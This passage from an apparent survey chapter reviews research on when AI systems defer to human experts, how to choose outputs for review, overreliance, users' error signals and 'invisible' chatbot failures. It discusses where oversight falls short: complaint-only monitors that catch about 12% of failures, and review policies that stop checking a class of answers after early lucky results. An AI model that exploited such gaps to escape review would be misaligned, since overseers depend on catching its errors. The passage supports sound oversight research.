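People's accuracy varies during a working day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A system trained on the radiologists' average accuracy would defer to them too little in the early morning and too much in the late morning.

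To address this, the researchers add a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. Its inputs include the current case and whether the expert was right the last time the system deferred and received the outcome. The researchers compared this method with standard learning to defer on three tasks, using simulated experts whose accuracy drifted.

| Task and expert | Standard | Drift-aware |
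|---|---|---|
| Photos, annotator 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Photos, annotator 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Photos, annotator 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, general cohort | AUC 0.792 | AUC 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency cohort | AUC 0.774 | AUC 0.806 |
| Abusive tweets, steadily declining expert | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Abusive tweets, expert who improves with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

For the photos, Mou and colleagues gave the simulated experts the accuracy curves of real annotators. When they replayed those annotators' actual answers instead, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although 200 answers were too few to confirm the smallest gain. The X-ray gains are weaker evidence of what would happen in hospitals, because the researchers amplified the drift to make the methods easier to distinguish.

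Most of the improvement came from the regular pattern of drift. Without feedback about the expert's answers, the system lost at most 0.36 points on the photos. Feedback mattered more when an annotator's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, where it added as much as 0.58 points. If a team's reviewers tire on a predictable schedule, knowing when in the shift a case comes up may provide most of the benefit. The team could also avoid keeping a record of each reviewer's mistakes, which Mou and colleagues warn an employer could use for surveillance.

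Reviewers can also be too busy. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) studied a language model whose users all share one queue for human experts. The model answers each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agree is its confidence level. The system either delivers the most common answer or puts the question in the queue, which has room for eight. It should defer when the expected loss from an error exceeds the marginal loss from a review, which includes the delay to later questions.

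In their experiments, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per time step for each waiting question. One question arrived at every step, but the experts had a 35% chance of completing a review in that time. Without congestion, Chow's rule would set the threshold for deferring to the experts at a 25% chance of error. With congestion, their formula gives a threshold of at least 30.6%, even when the queue is empty, and the threshold rises as the queue fills.

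The system also had to learn how often answers at each confidence level were right. Saketos and colleagues measured regret, the extra loss compared with a policy given these rates from the start. On the medical questions in MedMCQA, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers from the open model Qwen3-4B agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. A rule that treated agreement as a calibrated probability had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning algorithm. On two sets of mathematics problems, agreement was more informative, and the rule performed about as well as the basic version of the learning algorithm. The simulated experts were always right, so the experiments measure the effect of congestion but not of mistaken reviews.

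*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can defer to experts whose availability and accuracy change over time. After each case, the system receives feedback only on whether the answer it chose was right. It does not receive the correct label when its own answer is wrong, and it never receives the answers the other experts would have given. To keep learning about those experts, it sometimes picks at random from all available options. In the experiments, it did this up to half the time at first and about 3% of the time after 100,000 cases.

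The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, total regret grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T cases. The upper limit on average regret per case therefore falls by a factor of ten for every thousandfold increase in cases. They tested the method on 100,000 news items in four categories with three simulated experts. At first, each expert always labelled two categories correctly and guessed on the others. These specialities changed during the run, but the system continued to choose experts who were usually right on the cases it gave them.

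An expert's accuracy also depends on the information that comes with the case. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) train a system to choose an expert and a source of information together, such as a search result or additional details of a bank transaction. The system chooses before seeing what the source contains. For each expert, it finds the option, either a source or no source, with the lowest expected loss plus fees, and then compares the experts.

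Training the two choices with separate losses and multiplying them can give the wrong result. In an example from Montreuil and colleagues, the first expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second costs 0.20 either way. The first expert without advice is the best choice. But an exponential version of the multiplied loss scores each expert at twice the square root of the product of its two costs, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. It selects the second expert because the first expert's score includes the high cost of a source that the first would never use. Montreuil and colleagues propose a loss that avoids this mistake. Training with it gave the lowest average loss at every fee they tested on two datasets, one of them the fact-checking set FEVER, but these results come from development data, which they also used to choose part of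 the method.

### Asking the user

When an output may be wrong because the request is ambiguous, the system can ask the user a clarifying question before it acts. For example, if an employee's request could refer to more than one Lena, the system can ask the employee which one they meant, since an expert would not know.

A specific question can burden the user less than a general request to confirm or rephrase. The office assistant moved Lena Hoffmann's meeting at a 14% chance of error because holding the action back was a fifth as bad as an error. If asking "Lena Hoffmann or Lena Okafor?" is only a twentieth as bad as an error, the threshold falls to 5% and the assistant should ask. But each further question may be more annoying than the last, as the participants who taught Amershi and colleagues' robot found.

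Conformal prediction can be used to decide when to ask the user a question, without specifying how much worse an error is than a question. It produces a prediction set, a list of options that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. Suppose the assistant's developers have 99 past requests where they know what the user wanted. For each request, they compute a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. They then take the 95th lowest score, because 95% of (99 + 1) is 95. If that score is 0.90, the prediction set for a new request contains every option with a probability of at least 0.10.

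The probabilities are 0.86 for Hoffmann, 0.12 for Okafor and 0.02 for cancelling the meeting, so the set contains both Lenas and the assistant asks which one the employee meant. If the developers had chosen a rate of 90%, they would have used the 90th score. With that score at 0.75, an option would need a probability of at least 0.25, so only Hoffmann would remain and the assistant would move the wrong meeting.

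*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) applied this method to robots. A language model proposed several possible next actions, and the robot asked a person for help when the prediction set contained more than one of them. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot can take a wrong action only when the set omits the right one, and the developers set a limit on how often that happens.

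This guarantee requires new requests to resemble the calibration requests, and it holds only on average across requests. The sets could include the right option for 99% of requests with a unique name but for far fewer requests with two Lenas. The method also cannot help if the right option is missing from the model's list. Gibbs and Candès (2021) addressed changing conditions by adjusting the threshold as feedback arrives, but this requires the system to find out, during use, what users wanted.

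*Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) describes later work that divides the task differently. Straitouri and colleagues (2023) had experts choose a label from a prediction set, which gives them fewer options to consider, but the set may exclude the right label. In the method of Noorani and colleagues (2025), a person proposes the set, and the system removes unlikely options and adds ones the person may have overlooked.

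### Reviewing outputs after delivery

Many systems deliver their answers immediately, and staff review some of them later. A late review cannot stop the user from receiving a wrong answer, but the corrected answer may still help the user and can serve as training data. Mirrokni and colleagues study how to choose which answers to review. They use the term "editor" for anyone or anything that can check an answer more reliably than the original system, such as a human expert, a stronger model or the same model with more computing time.

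A Type I error is an unnecessary review, in which the editor confirms an answer unchanged. A Type II error occurs when nobody reviews an answer that the editor would have changed. Mirrokni and colleagues measure the Type I error rate as a share of reviewed answers and the Type II error rate as a share of skipped ones. If staff review the 150 flagged outputs in the running example, the Type I error rate is 90/150, or 60%, and the Type II error rate is 40/850, or 4.7%.

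The aim is to minimise Type II error while keeping Type I error below a tolerance ε and the total cost of reviews within a budget. If η(z) is the probability that the editor would change answer z, and c(z) is the cost of reviewing it, the authors prove that the best policy is to review when

η(z) > α + β · c(z)

An answer goes to a reviewer when its edit probability exceeds α + βc, where c is the time needed to review it. The base threshold α limits unnecessary reviews, and βc raises the threshold for answers that take longer to review. β is zero when there is enough time to review every answer above the base threshold. With α = 0.20 and β = 0.05, a short answer with c = 1 needs an edit probability above 25%, while a long mathematical derivation with c = 4 needs one above 40%.

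The earlier threshold for checking has the same form, with α = 0 and β = 1/20. That β was based on how serious an undetected error is, whereas in Edit Discovery β depends on the budget and every missed edit counts equally. A team that cares more about a wrong drug dose than a wrong film title would have to add its own weights.

In practice, nobody has the exact edit probabilities or the best values of α and β. The authors' algorithm, EDIT, therefore learns as batches of answers arrive:

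1. It gives each answer an estimated edit probability.
2. It finds the smallest β that keeps the batch within its budget, and sends the answers above the threshold to the editor.
3. It raises α if the editor confirmed more than a share ε of the reviewed answers, and lowers α if the editor confirmed fewer.
4. It uses the editor's decisions to improve its estimates.

α changes by γ × (confirmed share − ε), where γ is a step size, but it cannot fall below zero. If γ is 0.1, ε is 0.5 and the editor confirms four of five answers, α rises by 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 0.03.

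EDIT never exceeds its budget. Mirrokni and colleagues also prove that its average Type I error over T batches is at most ε + (1 + γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.1 and 250 batches, the limit is ε + 0.044. This bound holds for any sequence of answers and any estimate of the edit probability, even a random number, so it cannot guarantee that EDIT finds many errors.

The limit on unnecessary reviews can also be met when most reviews are unnecessary, because it applies to the average over batches, and a batch without any reviews counts as zero. In the test on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the tolerance was 50.5%. With random estimates, about 75% of the reviews were unnecessary because the editor simply confirmed the answer. The guarantee still held because EDIT had skipped many batches entirely.

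The main tests used answers from the open model Llama-3.3-70B to four sets of questions. Each run had 250 batches of ten answers, and the editor could review up to five per batch. EDIT's estimates came from a small text-encoding model with a classifier that learned from the editor's decisions. The alternative was to show Llama a whole batch and ask it which answers to review. The numbers of reviews below are calculated from the published results.

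| Questions | Method | Reviews | Reviews that led to an edit | Invalid answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | EDIT | 1,111 | 47% | 78% |
| | Llama selects | 941 | 44% | 62% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | EDIT | 1,250 | 66% | 70% |
| | Llama selects | 597 | 47% | 24% |
| PopQA (short factual questions) | EDIT | 771 | 75% | 41% |
| | Llama selects | 415 | 75% | 22% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | EDIT | 1,250 | 59% | 64% |
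| | Llama selects | 781 | 45% | 31% |

EDIT found more invalid answers on every set, partly because it used more of the available reviews. On PopQA, the same share of reviewed answers was invalid under both methods, so EDIT's whole advantage came from reviewing nearly twice as many. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a larger share of the answers EDIT selected was also invalid. Asking Llama for a separate edit probability for each answer gave mixed results. On MMLU-Pro, selecting answers by these estimates found 29% of the invalid ones, while selecting by random estimates found 40% but used more reviews.

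The tests may overstate how well the learned estimates would do on new questions. The researchers drew 2,500 answers with replacement from a fixed pool, and MATH-500 has only 500 problems. Many answers therefore came up several times, and the classifier could use the editor's earlier decisions on them, an advantage that Llama's own selections did not have.

These tests used an answer key in place of a human editor. In an audit of 200 answers, a human annotator agreed with the key on 193. But the annotator could see the reference answer, which a reviewer at work usually cannot, so the audit does not measure how many errors a reviewer would miss. Mirrokni and colleagues also did not test whether training on the edits improves a model.

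### Errors in answers that nobody reviews

Outside a benchmark, the correct answers aren't known in advance. A team can therefore measure how many of its reviews were unnecessary but not how many errors it missed, and its system learns only from the answers selected for review.

A system that estimates its error rate only from the answers people review can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose 20% of its answers about old contracts are wrong, but the first three that someone reviews are right, which has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of happening. If the system relies on the plain average, it now estimates a zero chance of error and stops sending these answers for review. It then receives no labels that could correct the estimate, however many wrong answers it delivers. Saketos and colleagues observed this failure in a version of their algorithm that used plain averages.

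Their main algorithm instead uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which stays low until there is enough evidence. With their experiment's settings, this estimate is still only about 1% after three right answers out of three. It may take up to 39 right answers in a row before the system stops deferring at that confidence level. This caution requires more reviews early on, but they provide labels that the system would stop collecting if it used a plain average.

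Selective review also makes the error rate among reviewed outputs differ from the overall rate. In the running example, 40% of the reviewed outputs are invalid, compared with 10% of all outputs. If a team trained a new detector only on the reviewed outputs, without correcting for the selection, the training data would not represent normal use.

A random audit can correct this. Suppose the team also reviews a random tenth of the 850 skipped outputs and finds 4 errors in 85. Each audited output had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so it should count ten times. The estimate is then 60 + 4 × 10, or 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, which is the true number in this example. Without this weighting, the combined reviews would give 64 errors in 235 outputs, or 27%, which is still far too high. Montreuil and colleagues use the same weighting for information that is missing from training records. They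 also show that the estimates become noisier as the chance of selection falls. With 4 errors in 85, the error rate among skipped outputs could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%.

Weighting works only if every output has some chance of review. EDIT has no random audit, so an answer whose estimated edit probability is below the threshold has no chance of review. The threshold falls again when reviews stop, but the answers with the highest estimates still go to the editor first, so a type of answer that EDIT wrongly rates as safe may stay unreviewed for a long time.

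A similar problem affects what the system learns about its experts. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers cannot notice when a tired expert has recovered, and they suggest deferring occasionally to find out. Such checks can recover much of their cost. At the costs used earlier, auditing 85 skipped outputs costs 85 units and finds errors worth 80. The team would therefore get an estimate of how many errors it is missing at a net cost of about 5 units.

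## Whether users notice wrong outputs and how they signal them

In the running example, the detector lets 40 invalid outputs through to users. The system receives no information about these errors unless an audit includes them, or users notice them and then do something it can record.

Overreliance means accepting a system's wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting its correct ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who search for information with chatbots, warns that underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance. Overall accuracy can hide either problem, since a user who accepts every output will still be right whenever the system is. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends measuring people's responses to correct and wrong outputs separately.

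### Experiments on rejecting wrong predictions

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested what a system should tell people when it defers a case to them. Their 198 participants judged whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras showed an animal. Each person judged 80 images that the system had deferred because its score was uncertain. For a quarter of the images, the screen showed no information about the model. For the rest, it showed the model's prediction, a notice that the model had deferred, or both. The researchers chose the images so that the model was right on half of them.

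Without any message, participants were right 58.4% of the time. The deferral notice alone raised this to 61.9%, while the prediction alone lowered it to about 56% (calculated from the published averages). The drop came from images the model got wrong. On these images, participants who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time (worse than guessing), compared with 50.6% in the other conditions.

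Seeing a correct prediction raised participants' accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, while seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to how often participants would have agreed with the model anyway. Without seeing the prediction, participants agreed with the model on 69.6% of the images it got right but only 44.9% of those it got wrong, so there were more answers for a wrong prediction to change. If both effects stayed the same size, showing the prediction would improve overall accuracy only when the model was right on more than 63% of the images. It was right on 57.7% of the full set of deferred images.

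The researchers suspect that the deferral notice made participants concentrate harder, but they did not measure this. They also don't expect the same pattern on every dataset. Still, teams that estimate the benefit of deferral from old human labels may be wrong, because participants' accuracy in this experiment changed with the message on the screen.

Users might catch more errors if they could probe the model. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with 18 participants, most of them master's and doctoral students in machine learning. Their model identifies a bird by dividing a photograph into 49 patches and matching these with patches in similar training images. Participants saw the predicted species and five matching images, then decided whether to accept the prediction. In the interactive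 version, they could also choose which patches the model used and see whether its prediction changed.

| 1,400 decisions, about half on wrong predictions | Fixed explanation | Interactive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| All decisions correct | 72.7% | 73.6% |

Even people who knew the technology accepted four in ten wrong predictions, and redirecting the model made no significant difference. Redirecting it could also mislead them. When a wrong prediction stayed the same after a participant redirected the model, participants rejected it only 52.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% when the model switched to the right species. An unchanged prediction is weak evidence of correctness for the same reason that ten identical answers are weak evidence of a founding year. Nguyen and colleagues point out that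 the birds were mostly well centred and clearly visible, so redirecting the model may help more in cluttered scenes.

Training might also help users notice wrong outputs. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) of Delft University of Technology asked 234 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. Participants judged each review unaided, then saw an AI system's advice, with the words that most influenced it highlighted, and gave a final answer. The advice was right for 80% of the reviews. Between two batches of ten reviews, 177 participants practised "debugging" the system on eight others. They corrected the highlights and decided whether the advice was right, and learned the answer after each review. The other 57 judged eight reviews without this feedback.

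After the training, participants were more sceptical of the AI's good advice but no better at resisting its bad advice, and accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 64% of the time before training and 61% after. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 38% of the time before training and 30% after.

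It is unclear how much of this the training caused. The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the trained groups and the control group. The training cases may also have made the AI seem less accurate than it was, because it was wrong on half of them. Participants underestimated the AI even before training, guessing on average that it had been right on 5.8 of the first ten reviews when it had been right on eight.

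### When explanations increase overreliance

Designers often add an explanation to help users judge an output, but this works only if users examine its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of current explanation methods, cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence, and so trusted the system more even when it was wrong. It also describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent reasons from GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations.

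Longer explanations can have the same effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which more elaborate explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, an assistant that gives 1987 as a company's founding year might also correctly name the founders, the first product and the home town. These details could make a reader more confident in the year without providing any evidence for it.

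Not every experiment finds this effect. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 1,058 people guessed ages from photographs of faces. Some also saw a model's guess, with or without a heatmap of the pixels that had influenced it. To test whether people would notice a bad explanation, some participants were given heatmaps from a second model that had learned to use the background, and others were given random heatmaps.

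| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and genuine heatmap | 8.0 |
| Guess and heatmap from the flawed model | 8.5 |
| Guess and random heatmap | 8.7 |

The model's guess improved accuracy, but none of the heatmaps significantly changed accuracy or how closely people followed the model. They therefore did not increase overreliance, and the absurd ones did not reduce it. Participants rated the random heatmaps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, not far below the 5.37 they gave the genuine ones. One participant said that the system recognised faces poorly but that the ages sounded mostly right.

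These results may differ because written reasons persuade people more than coloured pixels do, but none of the experiments compares the two directly. It is probably more useful to distinguish explanations by how much work they save. According to research reviewed in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A link to the company's entry in the commercial register would meet this condition, but a paragraph about the company's history would not.

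### Interfaces and training that helped

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides remedies for overreliance into those that make users consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is.

Cognitive forcing makes users think before they can accept an output, for example by requiring them to answer "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that it can reduce overreliance. But in the experiment cited in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, people did best on wrong predictions under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction may well remove the version that helps users catch the most errors. Making people commit to an answer first does not always help. When Chu and colleagues showed participants the model's guess only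 after they had made their own, the average error was 8.5 years, about the same as when the guess was shown immediately.

Some evidence suggests that links to sources and expressions of doubt help users reject wrong outputs. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports an experiment in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources made people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. In another experiment, people were less likely to rely on a wrong answer that began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the wording. However, language models sometimes fabricate sources, and expressions of doubt are useful only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

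Users may trust a system less without relying on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) presents an interface for asking questions about research papers, which links each claim in a language model's answer to evidence. Participants trusted the model less when they used the interface, but they did not rely less on the model's text when writing. The researchers suggest that learning the interface may have distracted participants from the writing, or that the interface's openness may have made the whole system seem trustworthy.

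The best format also depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports three studies. In one task, participants recovered from the AI's errors most often when they saw predicted probabilities and least often when they saw explanations written by a language model, although the differences were not statistically significant. Elsewhere in the studies, participants recovered most often when they saw explanations.

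Training worked better in a school than in Delft. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had attended a workshop on using language models judged the correctness of AI responses more accurately than a control group, particularly when the prompt was well specified. After accepting a vague prompt, the workshop students asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. The results may differ because the workshop covered how to question a system, while the Delft exercise repeatedly exposed one system's failures, but the tasks and participants differed too.

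### What users' signals can mean

A user who notices an error may signal it explicitly, through means such as corrections, complaints, ratings and failure reports, or implicitly, through behavior such as rephrasing, editing, interruption and abandonment. Any of these signals can also follow a valid output.

| Signal | Example | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | "The other Lena" | The user has changed her mind, or is herself mistaken |
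| Complaint | "This is useless" | The answer is true but unwelcome, or the service is slow |
| Rating | A thumbs-down | The user dislikes the tone or length, or pressed the wrong button |
| Failure report | "It missed my glasses because the frames are thin" | The user misunderstands what the system is for; even a real failure may have another cause |
| Rephrasing | "Move the Okafor meeting to Thursday" | The user has a new, similar request or wants a second version |
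| Editing | The user changes the time of a new appointment | Plans have changed, or the user is adapting a good draft |
| Interruption | The user stops an answer halfway | The user already has what she needs, or the telephone rings |
| Abandonment | The user closes the window | The answer was enough, or the user ran out of time |

A signal's value depends on how often it also follows valid outputs, which usually far outnumber invalid ones. Suppose users rephrase their request after half of the 40 invalid outputs in the running example and after a tenth of the 810 valid ones. Then 20 rephrasings follow an error and 81 do not. A rule that treats every rephrasing as a sign of error would be wrong four times out of five, and a model trained on the resulting labels would learn to reproduce those errors. Amazon's engineers have nevertheless found rephrasings by users of the voice assistant Alexa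 to be a useful source of corrections.

A sequence of actions can be more informative than any single one. If the employee undoes the move of Hoffmann's meeting, she may have changed her plans. But if she then immediately moves Okafor's meeting to the same Thursday slot, it is much more likely that the system confused the two people.

Positive signals are ambiguous as well. A user who thanks the assistant for the timetable may not yet have noticed that it is for the wrong San Jose. How users work with an answer can partly indicate whether they have checked it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identifies five patterns related to overreliance. People with low overreliance tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after verifying the model's response, while people with high overreliance kept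 returning to its responses. The researchers hope to detect overreliance during a task, when a warning could still help. However, such a warning would be about the user's habits, and the answer itself might be correct.

### Failures without a visible reaction

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, estimated how often users react visibly when a chatbot conversation goes wrong. They used WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof excluded immediate refusals and conversations marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, then randomly sampled 100,000 of the remaining English-language conversations.

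Three language models, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, tagged conversations for 50 possible signals in the assistant's behaviour, such as a factual error, and 13 in the user's, such as a correction or a repeated request. Opus 4.6 then read a short report of these tags, without the conversation itself, and decided whether there had been a failure. It classed a failure as visible if the user had reacted, for instance by correcting the assistant, complaining or restating the request, and as invisible otherwise. Mixed conversations contained both kinds.

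| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of conversations with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| Total | 62,557 | 100% |

The total is 63% of all the conversations. Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor that checks only for overt signs, such as complaints, would catch 12% of failures. If it also flagged the mixed conversations, its share would rise to 21%, but it would miss some of the failures within them.

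The most common type of invisible failure is "the walkaway", in which the user leaves without getting a resolution or saying that anything went wrong. In "the silent mismatch", the assistant pursues a plausible goal that isn't the user's, as with the timetable for the wrong San Jose. In "the confidence trap", it states something false with more certainty than is justified, and the user accepts it. Less common types include conversations that drift from the user's goal, loops in which the assistant ignores corrections, unacknowledged contradictions and incomplete recoveries. A conversation can belong to several types. Only ten conversations were put in a residual category for unexplained failures.

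A failure can be invisible to developers even when the user notices it. A user who sees at once that an answer is wrong may close the window without complaining, and a user who believes the answer has no reason to complain. A developer who counts complaints cannot tell these cases apart, but a better explanation or a hedge could help only the user who was deceived.

Single-message conversations also inflate the invisible share of failures. In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user wrote only one message, so there was no later message in which to object. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with several turns, the invisible share fell from 79% to 50%. The 50% figure is a better guide to how often users who continue a conversation stay silent about a failure, but a company whose users behaved like WildChat's would find about 79% of failures invisible in its logs.

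To see whether newer models fail in the same way, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer the prompts from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models, but some problems became more common. For example, the taggers marked 27.9% of Sonnet's answers as giving more than the user had asked for, compared with 17.2% of the originals.

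Potts and Sudhof also report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. This finding means little, because no user saw the new answers or could have reacted to them. The re-run is evidence that newer models fail less often on these prompts, but it cannot show whether people now notice more of the failures.

The tags are uncertain. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on the type of failure in 94% of cases when both worked from a short summary of signals, but in 86% when they read the conversations. Two judges who read the same summary will tend to agree even if it is wrong. Agreement corrected for chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.49 on whether a conversation contained a factual error, which is one of the signals the summary draws on, and 0.70 on whether the user had corrected the assistant. The researchers reviewed some conversations by hand when they developed the categories,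 but they did not measure the final tags against human judgements.

The failure rates are also hard to reconcile. If 41.7% of single-message conversations contained a failure, about 98% of the longer ones would need to contain one for the overall rate to reach 63%. Longer conversations offer more chances to fail, but a rate so close to 100% suggests that the taggers defined failure broadly when tagging them. The 79% is therefore best read as a rough estimate for one collection of conversations with older models.

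Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, which Potts and Sudhof attribute to expert users and the ease of checking whether code runs. They associate silent mismatches particularly with creative writing. A developer who compares products by the number of complaints could therefore conclude that a system works well in a field where errors are just hard to spot.

### How asking for feedback affects trust

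Because so many users give no signal, a developer might ask them for one. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) studied how this request affects the people who comply. Their 153 participants reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes that a system had supposedly drawn around human faces. The researchers had actually placed the boxes by hand and made 18 of the 90 results wrong.

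All participants said whether each result was right. About half also had to correct the errors by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones, and the researchers told them the system would learn from these corrections between rounds. A 45-second pause after each round made the supposed update more believable. In both groups, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds for some participants, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

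Participants who gave corrections rated the system as less accurate and trusted it less than those who gave none, even though everyone saw the same total number of errors. This was true whether the system improved or got worse. The researchers had expected people to trust the system more when it seemed to respond to their corrections. Participants noticed when the system improved, and were then more confident that it was using their corrections than those who saw constant accuracy. However, this did not make up for the loss of trust.

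Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an error makes it more memorable, since participants spent more effort on wrong results than on right ones. Having to make corrections may also have annoyed them. The effects were fairly small, and the request for corrections accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. Participants had to give feedback on every image, which is unusual outside an experiment, and optional feedback might have a different effect. Honeycutt and colleagues also cite earlier research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people were more willing to use an imperfect system if they could correct it, so a user may trust a system less and still prefer being able to correct it.

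Collecting implicit signals would avoid drawing attention to errors, but it provides less detail than explicit feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues mention a system that recommended research papers based on users' behaviour and made significantly better recommendations once users also stated which topics interested them.

### Collecting and testing failure reports

A written report can help a developer work out what to fix, whereas a thumbs-down shows only that something displeased the user. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) presents Deblinder, a tool for finding recurring errors in such reports. A software bug report can include a trace of the code that failed, but machine-learning models provide no comparable trace, so developers need many reports of the same problem to identify a pattern.

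The most useful question to ask users about an error depends on the task. If a classifier has missed someone's glasses, the error is obvious, so the useful question is why the user thinks it happened. If a model has written a wrong caption for a photograph, the developer first needs to know how it is wrong. Cabrera and colleagues collected 163 reports about classifier errors and 55 about wrong captions from paid online workers.

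Deblinder extracts key phrases from the reports and places them on a map where phrases with similar meanings, such as "frames" and "rims", lie close together. More frequent phrases appear larger. The developer selects related reports and forms a hypothesis, for example that the classifier misses glasses with clear frames.

The developer then needs to test the hypothesis. Failure reports describe only failures, so the model may handle most people with clear frames correctly. Users may also be wrong about the cause. If everyone who reported clear frames was also wearing their glasses low on the nose, the position might be causing the failures. Deblinder therefore lets the developer search the web for more photographs of people with clear frames and count how many the model gets right. The developer can also darken the frames in an existing photograph and see whether the prediction changes.

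Ten practitioners, eight of them doctoral candidates, tried the tool on the glasses classifier, which was over 99% accurate overall. Seven hypothesized thin, clear or missing rims, five dark or tinted lenses, and four covered eyes. To test whether these hypotheses were useful, the researchers retrained the classifier with 673 extra photographs chosen to match the most common ones. At almost every size of the original training set, the retrained classifier did better than a version given 644 other new photographs of people with and without glasses. The advantage shrank as the original training set grew, probably because several hundred photographs make little difference among tens of thousands.

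The experiment does not test whether users would have noticed the errors. The workers saw only photographs that the researchers knew the model had got wrong, and were asked to explain the failure. In ordinary use, people would have to find the failures themselves. The practitioners thought reports would work best where users can understand both the input and the output. Most people can see that a caption is wrong when it mentions a frisbee and the dog has none, but few could spot a wrong prediction from financial data.

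## Revising an output after a user objects

When a user objects, the system can produce a new output in the same session, using the original request, the first output and the objection as input. The model's weights stay the same, so the system can repeat the error in the next session unless the developers store the correction or retrain the model.

### Fixing one word and recomputing the rest

Interactive machine translation is the clearest case. The system proposes a complete translation, and a human translator reads it from left to right, stops at the first wrong word and types the right one. The system treats everything up to and including that word as correct and computes the most probable ending:

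ê = argmaxₑ P(e | source, prefix)

Here the source is the original sentence, the prefix is the part the translator has approved, and e is a possible ending.

Suppose the system translates the French sentence "L'avocat n'est pas mûr" as "The lawyer is not mature". "Avocat" can also mean avocado, and "mûr" ripe. When the translator replaces "lawyer" with "avocado", the system changes the rest to "is not ripe", which is far more probable after the new word, so one correction fixes both errors. Researchers measure the translator's effort by the word-stroke ratio, the number of words she enters divided by the length of the final text, which is 1/5, or 20%, here.

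The translator's correction strictly constrains the new output, which must begin with "The avocado". The system can also tell from the correction's position where the error is and which words were right. In a chat, a language model receives the objection only as more text. It may leave the error, change a part that was right, or accept a false correction.

### Revision with and without feedback

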